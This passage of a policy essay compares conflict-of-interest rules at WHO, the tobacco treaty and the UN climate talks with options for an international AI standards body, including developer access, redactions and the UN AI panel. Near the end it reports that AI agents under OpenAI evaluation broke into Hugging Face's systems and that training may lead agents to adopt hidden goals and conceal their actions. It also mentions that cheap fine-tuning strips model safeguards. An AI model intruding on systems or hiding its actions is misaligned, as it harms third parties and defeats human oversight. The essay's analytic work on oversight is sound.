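WHO's framework binds its staff at headquarters and in regional and country offices. Its definition of a private sector entity covers companies, trade associations, and state-owned enterprises that act like private ones, so it would include IATA and many state-owned airlines.

An organisation that wants to work with WHO goes through these steps:

1. It gives WHO information about its funding, governance and affiliations.
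2. WHO checks this against other sources to establish what kind of organisation it is.
3. WHO assesses the risks of the particular proposal.
4. WHO accepts the proposal, refuses it or attaches conditions, and publishes a summary in a public register.

WHO can use a simpler procedure for low-risk proposals, such as repeated ones. Member states can read the full reports, and the Executive Board, a body of government-designated members, oversees the system. If an organisation breaks the rules, WHO may warn it or end the relationship. If WHO finds that it should not have accepted money, it must return it.

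WHO limits companies much more strictly than ICAO does. A company may give WHO evidence, but it may not help develop advice or take part in decisions, and its money may not pay for work on norms and standards. WHO accepts no secondees from companies and allows no commercial exhibitions at its meetings, although companies may contribute to a meeting's overall costs. Business associations that attend the governing bodies must declare their delegates' affiliations.

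WHO excludes the tobacco and arms industries altogether, and requires other organisations to disclose any links to them in its *Tobacco/Arms Related Disclosure Statement for Non-State Actors*. WHO applied the exclusion in 2017, when Philip Morris International, a cigarette maker, promised about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same.

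Outside tobacco and arms, the framework does not exclude companies whose activities harm health and conflict with WHO's policies, but it requires "particular caution" with them. G2H2, a network of health campaign groups in Geneva, objects that the framework fails to define a conflict of interest beyond those two industries. This matters most for makers of products such as baby formula and sugary drinks, who can argue that they are part of the solution to health problems. A general ban would be hard to draft, though, because a food company may sell both harmful and useful products.

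The framework also leaves out individual experts. According to WHO, separate rules on declaring interests apply to people who advise it in their own capacity. After a declaration, WHO may let an expert take part, exclude the expert from one decision, or drop the expert from the group. In 2019 WHO withdrew two guidelines on opioid painkillers, dating from 2011 and 2012, after two members of the US Congress accused Purdue, an opioid manufacturer, of influencing the guidelines. The guidelines predate the framework, but a framework about organisations would not by itself have kept an expert with a conflict of interest off the drafting group.

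### Shielding tobacco policy

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, as quoted in WHO's guidelines, requires the treaty's more than 180 parties to "protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Corporate Accountability (2023), a campaign group, describes this as a prohibition on any role for the industry in policymaking. The text is weaker, because it lets each party decide how to protect its policies and applies "in accordance with national law".

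The guidelines the parties adopted in 2008 go further but are not binding. They advise governments to meet the industry only when necessary and in public, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others. They also advise governments to keep the industry's employees out of their delegations to the treaty's conferences, a restriction that ICAO does not place on airline employees.

Each government enforces the Article at home. Fooks, Smith and colleagues found large differences in how far the parties had followed the guidelines. State ownership makes the problem harder, as it does in aviation. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, so the government profits from the sales that its health policy is supposed to reduce.

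The parties have more control over their own meetings. In 2014 they rejected Interpol's application to become an observer, after it had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International. But in 2017 Reuters reported, based on leaked documents, that the company had run a secret campaign to influence the treaty's 2016 conference in Delhi and had met a delegate there. In 2018 the parties decided that delegates, observers, journalists and members of the public must declare any conflict of interest with the industry. Declarations would not stop secret meetings, but they make it riskier for a delegate to hide a job or payment from the industry.

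### Naming employers at the UN climate talks

The UN climate talks admit fossil fuel companies and rely on disclosure. Since 2023 the secretariat has asked everyone who registers to state their employer and their relationship to the government or organisation that nominated them. It publishes the answers but does not verify them all.

The rule made company employees in state delegations easier to find. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 636 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2022 conference and 2,456 in 2023, and attributed part of the increase to the new rule. Total attendance also rose steeply that year, so the two counts do not show how much the companies' presence grew.

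In 2025 the secretariat also began asking participants from outside government who was paying for them to attend, but government delegates did not have to answer. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that more than half of the people in national delegations that year had withheld their affiliation or chosen a vague category such as "guest". Even so, InfluenceMap points out that position papers at the climate talks are public and that delegates sign no non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can compare a delegate's job with the delegation's position. Outsiders cannot make that comparison at CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee.

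### Which routes stay open

| Route | ICAO | IAEA | WHO | Tobacco treaty | UN climate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association seat | Open, with votes on some panels | Open, without a vote | Open, without a vote | Closed to the tobacco industry | Open, with disclosure |
| State delegate employed by a firm | Open, without disclosure | Open for experts who accompany a representative | Open | Guidelines advise against it, and delegates declare ties | Open, with disclosure that many avoid |
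| Secondee | Policy does not list companies as sponsors, but a state might send an airline employee | Open if the donor state agrees | Closed to companies | Closed to companies, because WHO hosts the secretariat | Outside the disclosure rule |
| Data supplier | Open, often in confidence | Open | Open, with publication where possible | Companies report to governments that require it | Open |
| Event sponsor | Open | Companies may exhibit at conferences | No exhibitions, but companies may help pay for a meeting | Closed to the tobacco industry | Open through the host country |

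WHO's framework is strict about companies that take part in their own name, but it does not cover a company employee whom a government puts in its delegation. Only the tobacco treaty's guidelines try to prevent this. Governments guard the right to choose their own delegates, and an international secretariat has little power to question the choice. Usually it can only publish the name of the delegate's employer.

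Influence through supplied data is the hardest kind to prevent, because the body needs the data. A declaration of interest shows that a figure came from a manufacturer, but it does not enable anyone else to check the figure.

### Do strict rules drive out expertise?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules need not deprive a body of expertise, even though the people with conflicts are often the ones who know the subject. The best evidence comes from the drug industry, which has detailed knowledge of its products and a large financial interest in WHO's advice. *WHA 69, 11.3 Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), a statement by the drug makers' international association, IFPMA, welcomed WHO's framework for dealing with outside organisations. IFPMA thought it would give public and private organisations an "equitable voice". The statement is from the day before the World Health Assembly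 adopted the framework, so it shows what the companies expected and not how they behaved afterwards. But the framework gave them little reason to leave, because they can still present evidence and work with WHO on developing medicines.

The tobacco treaty is a harder test because it excludes the industry. Governments could learn without cigarette makers that smoking causes cancer and that higher taxes reduce smoking, but rules on what a cigarette may contain and emit depend much more on technical knowledge of the product. WHO built its own expertise through a network of government, university and other independent laboratories, which it set up in 2005 to develop test methods. Progress was slow nonetheless. The parties adopted guidelines on contents and emissions in 2010 and amended them in 2012, but the versions published in WHO (2013) were still only "partial". The industry's absence may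 have contributed, but the chemistry is difficult, and governments also disagreed about how far to regulate.

ICAO would lose far more by excluding industry than the tobacco treaty does. Manufacturers supplied most of the CO2 values behind ICAO's latest aircraft standard, and no network of public laboratories could have supplied them instead. ICAO also wants air transport to thrive, whereas the tobacco treaty exists to shrink its industry's market. WHO's treatment of drug companies is therefore the better comparison. If ICAO applied it, a Boeing engineer could still bring test results to a panel and answer questions, but would not help draft the recommendation or vote on it. The panel would lose some help with the wording, and a small change in wording can make a rule impossible for manufacturers to meet. It could recover much of that help by asking manufacturers to comment publicly on the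 draft.

Strict rules also take time to follow. WHO's Director-General may relax the procedures in a health emergency, when the normal checks could be too slow, but must then tell member states and justify the decision. The rules can also be harder on organisations with fewer resources. The framework puts a patients' group through the same basic checks as a drug company, which has lawyers to deal with the paperwork. Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported that governments were satisfied with the framework when they adopted it, while outside organisations disagreed over whether it did too much or too little.

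## Where developers' influence would enter an AI standards body

Governments that set up an international body for AI could write conflict-of-interest rules into its founding documents. How much these rules achieve depends on where developers' influence enters. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models, know far more about those models than any government does.

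Pressure for such a body is growing. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

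*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions that governments might need. The one closest to ICAO and the IAEA, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Of the paper's eleven authors, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and one was a contractor for OpenAI. People from the industry therefore helped shape the idea from the start, though this does not make the proposal a bad one.

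Robert Trager, another of the eleven, led a second proposal that year, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, under which an international body would certify national regulators instead of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested building an International AI Agency out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Under his proposal, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import advanced chips.

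*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty of its own. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese contributors, favours a system centred on the United Nations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions alone cannot contain open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and calls for a body with a role like the IAEA's that relies partly on checks built into chips.

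| Proposal | What the body would do | Industry's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Set standards, support governments, perhaps monitor | The body could include companies, and could monitor "in association with industry groups" |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certify national regulators | Companies answer to their own government |
| Belfield, 2024 | Promote AI research and access, and monitor safeguards | Companies submit risk assessments, which may draw on industry's best practice |
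| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Oversee audits through national institutes, which could pause development | Developers undergo audits of their models, security and management |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Coordinate governance through the UN | Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the report |
| Gomes, 2026 | Combine international standards with checks in hardware | Companies that deploy modified models carry legal liability |

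Belfield's agency would have the same double task as the IAEA, so its claim to be disinterested would need the same caution.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals, including those by Belfield and by Ho and colleagues, all depend on technical mechanisms, such as chips that meter their own use, that do not yet work well enough for the purpose. This is a serious problem for monitoring but matters less for writing standards, which requires committees and expertise but does not depend on such chips.

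### Who would vote and who would write

Governments could easily write a treaty that lets only them make decisions. Extending that control to the technical content would be harder, because AI changes faster than ICAO makes rules.

Most proposals regulate models above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so the choice determines whether the rules cover a handful of companies or a large part of the industry. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, while a new ICAO standard takes about two years to adopt. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold in two years. At that rate, by the time a threshold was adopted, developers could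 build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute and stay below the limit.

An AI standards body would probably vote on general aims and leave the thresholds and tests to a quicker technical group. Ho and colleagues suggest that it might have to work with "faster-moving expert bodies". The IAEA already does something similar with its Safety Guides, which regulators approve without a vote by the governments on its Board. But many of the people able to write the thresholds and tests for AI work for developers.

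The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the detail to technical standards and codes of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act gives these instruments unusually strong weight compared with earlier EU product rules. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), run by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. Its experts come through national standards bodies, as at ISO, so company staff can sit on it directly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. That figure doesn't measure their influence, and some of the consultants may have had no AI developers as clients.

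Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, and developers, academics and campaign groups commented on successive versions. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation still shaped the code significantly. Industry did not get everything it wanted, since Meta refused to sign.

The same paper gives the example of a developer who checks a standard for how accurate an AI agent must be and finds general measures and methods, but no level at which the agent is accurate enough to sell. The standard leaves that commercially important judgement to the company. Industry may not have caused this gap, because no single figure would suit both a medical assistant and a shopping agent.

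*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also warns that developers' proprietary protocols could capture a standard, as the patented radio design could in the earlier example. It finds that small firms and poorer countries are underrepresented in standards work. AI has fewer large firms than aviation. IATA represents over 370 airlines, which must first agree among themselves, whereas Belfield expects international rules to concentrate on five to ten AI companies. Each could afford to send its own specialists to every working group.

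### Who would speak for governments

Governments hire many of their AI specialists from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves are not evidence of bias, and an institute that refused to hire from developers would struggle to test anything. But they make a shared outlook more likely, and the pool of specialists is smaller than in aviation.

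The institutes also depend on the companies for access. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting a loss of control over AI, notes that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, cannot penalise a developer or order it to delay a model. Developers trust the British institute enough to let it test models before release. The paper cites earlier research warning that such closeness risks regulatory capture and reduces willingness to pursue stricter enforcement. An official may reasonably fear that the institute will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report, and would still have that fear when representing the country at an international body.

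The US government has agreed to leave part of the work to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, partner with an "independent external auditor" and have a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". The accord leaves room for later legislation. Until then, an American delegate could present the companies' own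 commitments as national policy, even if no company employee were in the delegation.

The American government does not always act on its developers' behalf, however. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In aviation, home governments have rarely treated their leading manufacturers so harshly, and the FAA was among the last regulators to ground Boeing's 737 MAX.

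Governments may favour their developers for strategic reasons even when no company asks them to. As with state ownership, the interests of government and firm are then hard to separate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that an AI body would have to recognise the leading AI powers in some way. If it reserved seats for them, as the IAEA's Board does for nuclear powers, the United States and China would in practice have permanent seats. These two countries also have the most to lose from rules that slow their companies.

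### Data that only developers hold

The third premise, that governments can check the technical content, looks weakest for AI. The best evidence comes from METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, and its dealings with Anthropic.

METR's access grew over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full and redacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from what the report flagged, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

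METR could also disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and question wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

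The next assessment, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

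Anthropic's scores on one benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Choosing between such explanations requires knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

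According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not examine most of the reasons behind METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its interpretation as well as its access.

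Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is credible, since details of what speeds up AI research would help competitors, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI has a further reason to keep them secret. Because commercial and safety concerns call for the same redactions, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. By contrast, an engine manufacturer that withholds test data at ICAO cannot usually claim that publishing it would endanger the public.

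Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a public version can leave out. The table uses the account in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and METR's November range, as reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Source | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
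| METR's calculation from the private figures | 1.97 on one leading indicator |
| METR's November estimate for model capabilities | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The public wording removed the doubt expressed in the private version. The statements don't contradict one another, though, and nothing in the table suggests that Anthropic published a false number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A government with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

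Developers set the terms of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. It is unclear whether these terms governed the November assessment, but if they did, redactions that removed most of the key evidence counted as "narrow". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) admits four organisations, including METR, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

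These terms improve on CAEP's non-disclosure agreements because METR could tell the public that evidence was missing. But CAEP's government modellers received the manufacturers' figures and could run them again, while an AI committee that relied on published assessments would get the conclusions without most of the inputs.

Governments might not demand more information from AI developers. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. A government that would protect company secrets in a treaty on biological weapons may well do the same for AI models, on which it expects its future economy to depend.

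### Relying on the developer's home government

The fourth premise is that governments judge for themselves whether companies comply. In aviation most of them rely on the State of Design, and governments in an AI body would probably do the same. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and in nine of those countries the centres have no AI chips. Most governments could not run a large evaluation even if a developer gave them the model. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would solve the shortage of chips but not the shortage of specialists.

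Importing countries would also know less about the home government's review than they do in aviation. The FAA publishes its airworthiness rules, so a foreign regulator can at least see what the FAA meant to check. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A foreign government told that a model had passed would not know which tests the model had faced.

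Ho and colleagues suggest that states could push other countries to comply by refusing to import AI from those without the body's certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without "ICAO-certification". But ICAO issues no certificate of that kind, and governments that could turn an aircraft away mostly rely on another regulator's approval. Trager's plan to certify national regulators has a similar weakness, because it would work only if the certifying body could tell a good AI regulator from a poor one, which requires the same specialists and data.

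Governments would also find it harder to act on their own after an accident. In March 2019 they could ground the MAX in a day because the aircraft were in their airspace or on their registers. They could block an AI service that runs on servers abroad, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A model that a developer uses only inside its own company never reaches an importing country, so only the home government would have any authority over it. METR's study of the four developers in early 2026 examined the risk that AI agents used this way might pursue aims nobody intended.

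Rivalry between the United States and China could partly make up for this. Neither is likely to trust the other's approvals, so each has a reason to examine the other's models. Europe and Canada, by contrast, were used to relying on the FAA before the crashes. Smaller countries might benefit from the criticism these examinations produce, but they would have to separate the technical findings from the politics.

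### Where aviation and nuclear power are poor guides

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has countless uses, is hard to detect, changes quickly and depends heavily on private developers. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The failures that teach the most about industry influence concern evidence.

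Aviation regulators can count fatal crashes per million flights, and nuclear regulators have decades of data on valves and pumps. AI has no comparable record. Guterres asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, which would begin to build one. Until that record exists, arguments about risk depend on tests, and Scholefield and colleagues describe the science of these tests as immature. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In a reactor accident analysis, by contrast, the regulator knows which temperatures must stay below which limits.

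Weak tests make the burden of proof more important. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil, whom Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, would make developers show that a model is safe. Gaps in the public evidence help developers if regulators must prove danger but count against them if they must prove safety, though developers would still have a large say in which tests to run and report.

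AI also lacks two groups that help aviation and nuclear regulators question industry. Airline pilots hold state licences, use the product daily and have a federation with votes on some ICAO panels. AI researchers need no licence and have no such federation, and those who know the newest models best usually work for the company that trained them. AI also has no organisation as established as Germany's GRS, which can check a reactor vendor's calculation with its own computer code. METR comes closest, but it depends on developers inviting it in.

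In some ways AI is easier to check than an aircraft, because anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. This would give an AI committee independent data on at least some models. But Gomes cites an experiment in which further training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undermine a model's safeguards, so a test of the original is weak evidence about the versions that others make from it. METR also could not have used open weights to answer its question about Anthropic, because you cannot tell from a finished model how fast a company's research is moving.

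Rival developers can test each other's public models too, and they have the skill and motive to find faults. ICAO benefited similarly when manufacturers and airlines disagreed about lithium batteries. But AI developers also share interests, such as keeping training methods secret and limiting auditors' powers, and a committee should expect less criticism from them on those subjects.

Several developers have asked for rules, whereas airlines and manufacturers less often asked for safety rules. Hatz traces one proposal for an IAEA-like body to a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues. In 2026, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Such requests may well be sincere,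 but airlines also asked for a single global rule on emissions and supported one that was cheap for them. A company's support for a rule is better evidence of good faith when the rule would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, or when the company does not yet comply with it.

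## Using developers' expertise while limiting their control

An AI standards body needs developers' knowledge but has to keep them from controlling the rules. Whether it can do both depends on which jobs it gives them and who else can check their work.

### Advising, drafting, deciding and certifying

Developers could have four roles in an AI standards body. They could advise by supplying evidence and opinions, draft the standards, vote on them, or certify that a particular model complies.

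Developers can safely advise as long as they do it on the record, because governments remain free to ignore their advice. If developers made the decisions, the rules could no longer be called public. Some decisions look like drafting, though, such as setting a numerical limit in a technical annex.

A developer can run tests and submit the results, but a public official should decide whether the system complies. A body short of staff will be tempted to delegate that decision because certifying can look like routine technical work. The 737 MAX is a reason not to, since Boeing employees made many of the findings that the aircraft complied.

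It is harder to decide what role developers should have in drafting. A developer's engineer may be the only person present who knows that a test, as worded, would give a different score each time. But whoever writes the first draft has more influence over the text than its reviewers do. An AI standards body could follow the IAEA, where a staff officer controls the text that outside experts help write, but the officer would have to know enough to reject bad wording. The body could also publish who proposed each passage.

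### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a body in which members with industry ties can only advise, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to its *FAQ*, the Panel assesses evidence but sets no rules, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Conflicts of interest should be easier to manage there than in a body that writes standards.

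An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, and the UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, as on ICAO's panels, but trade associations have no right to nominate them. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

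Several members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have industry ties. The panel's *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a research laboratory. Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members have their main job at a large American technology company. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for developing countries, recalls that governments readily agreed to protect the panel from such companies but argued over how much to protect it from governments.

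The rule on declaring interests changed during the negotiations. In June 2025 the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft that only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. Its July draft (United Nations, 2025) made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. The final resolution requires candidates to disclose interests that "may affect" their impartiality, so it still covers some potential conflicts, and members must keep their declarations up to date. It does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on recusal. The European Commission (2025) promised to publish the declarations of members of the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, including interests that others might reasonably see as compromising.

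The UN panel's leaders have to write its procedures themselves. Britain asked them to make the procedures public, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, July 2026) found that the panel's report contained no individual declarations and named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave. The paper did not treat this as evidence of capture. It proposed a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no donor could attach its money to a particular output. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

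In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing the declarations of interest and the sums involved from the start would have let readers judge these ties for themselves.

The panel has still criticised developers. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share, and that assurance therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the panel's first short brief, which dealt with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI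 was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that basic security had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide their actions.

These findings are some evidence that a panel can include company scientists without being lenient toward companies, but the evidence is not strong, because no member works for OpenAI and harsh general findings do little harm to any single firm. Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel relied on developers' own test scores for much of its account of what AI can do, a problem that a conflict rule for members does not address.

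### Seats, names and money

A standards body would need stricter rules than the panel, because its texts would bind companies. The simplest is to give developers non-voting seats, as the IAEA does for industry associations, instead of the votes that ICAO gives some associations on its panels. Developers would still have influence wherever the committee worked by consensus. However, a committee that didn't need developers' votes might pay less attention to whether its rules were practical.

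An AI standards body that published affiliations, drafts and comments would follow the example of the IAEA's tables of comments and replies and avoid the secrecy of ICAO's environmental committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes releasing the UN panel's reports as preliminary drafts once a working group has approved them. Openness also helps protect rules from legal challenge. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* warns that AI companies could overturn EU decisions in court if the expert panel behind them was not impartial. The drawback is that people speak less frankly in public, and some arguments will move to private conversations.

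**Limits on nominees from one firm** would prevent a delegation like the 41 people aircraft manufacturers sent to ICAO's environmental meeting in 2025. The UN panel's limit of two members per affiliation is a start, but five developers could still hold ten of its forty seats. A standards body would need a second limit for all developers combined. It would also have to treat a developer and its large investors as one group, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have stakes in Anthropic. A tight limit could exclude the one specialist a working group needs, so the group should be able to call witnesses who do not count towards the limit.

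**Paying independent experts** would correct a weakness at both ICAO and the IAEA, where participants usually need somebody else to pay for their travel. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the UN panel's members are unpaid, so they need another employer. Paid experts would be expensive, because the body would have to compete with developers' salaries. Their knowledge would also become outdated quickly once they left a laboratory, and a waiting period before they could return to one would deter some of them.

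**Funded seats for counterweights** would go to people with a reason to oppose developers, such as consumer groups, security researchers and the staff of small countries' regulators. They would fill gaps like those the air traffic controllers' federation leaves on ICAO's panels. The panel's brief on AI capacity, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, suggests what such members could add. Users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, and tests written with native speakers let a country see how a system performs in its own language. But whoever distributes the money can favour friendly critics. The UN resolution encourages companies to help pay for participants from developing countries, provided the contributions are public. A standards body should refuse such contributions from the companies it regulates.

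### Tests, data and a second review

Seating rules will not help much if developers supply all the evidence. With its **own test laboratory and computing power**, the body could run independent tests, as the American nuclear regulator did when it sponsored its own tests of a Westinghouse reactor design, and as governments did in the fire tests behind ICAO's limit on battery charge. The laboratory would need to run frontier models but not train them. It would still depend on industry for equipment. Tech Policy Press points out that a country's own data centres may run on Nvidia chips and on Microsoft or Amazon cloud services. An AI body that rented computing from Microsoft to test OpenAI's models would be paying one of OpenAI's investors.

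A **right to raw data** would fix a weakness in ICAO's work on aircraft emissions, where governments ran their own models on figures that manufacturers had chosen to supply. For AI, the right should cover complete test records and should not depend on each company's terms, as outside assessors' access now does. Belfield describes a check that yields narrower data. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that replies too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The check protects secrets well because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, but it doesn't show what a model can do. Raw test records are more useful and more sensitive, and governments would have to pass laws to make companies hand them over.

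**A second country's review before an approval is accepted abroad** would correct the practice of relying on one regulator's judgement, which let the 737 MAX into service around the world. Even if the second reviewer repeated only the decisive tests, the review would add weeks or months to each release and expose secrets. According to Hatz, a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that sharing information about complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. China would be a demanding reviewer of an American model, and for that reason would probably not get access to it. An ally would get access but might defer to Washington, as Europe once did to the FAA.

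### One limit under two sets of rules

Suppose a government proposes that no company may release a model that can break into more than 20 of 100 simulated computer networks without human help. The figure of 20 will attract most of the attention, but the number of attempts matters more. Take a model that succeeds one time in ten at every network. With a single attempt at each, it breaks into about 10. With ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

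1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

so it breaks into about 65. The same model passes under one wording and fails badly under the other. Real attackers can try again, so ten attempts is the more realistic test.

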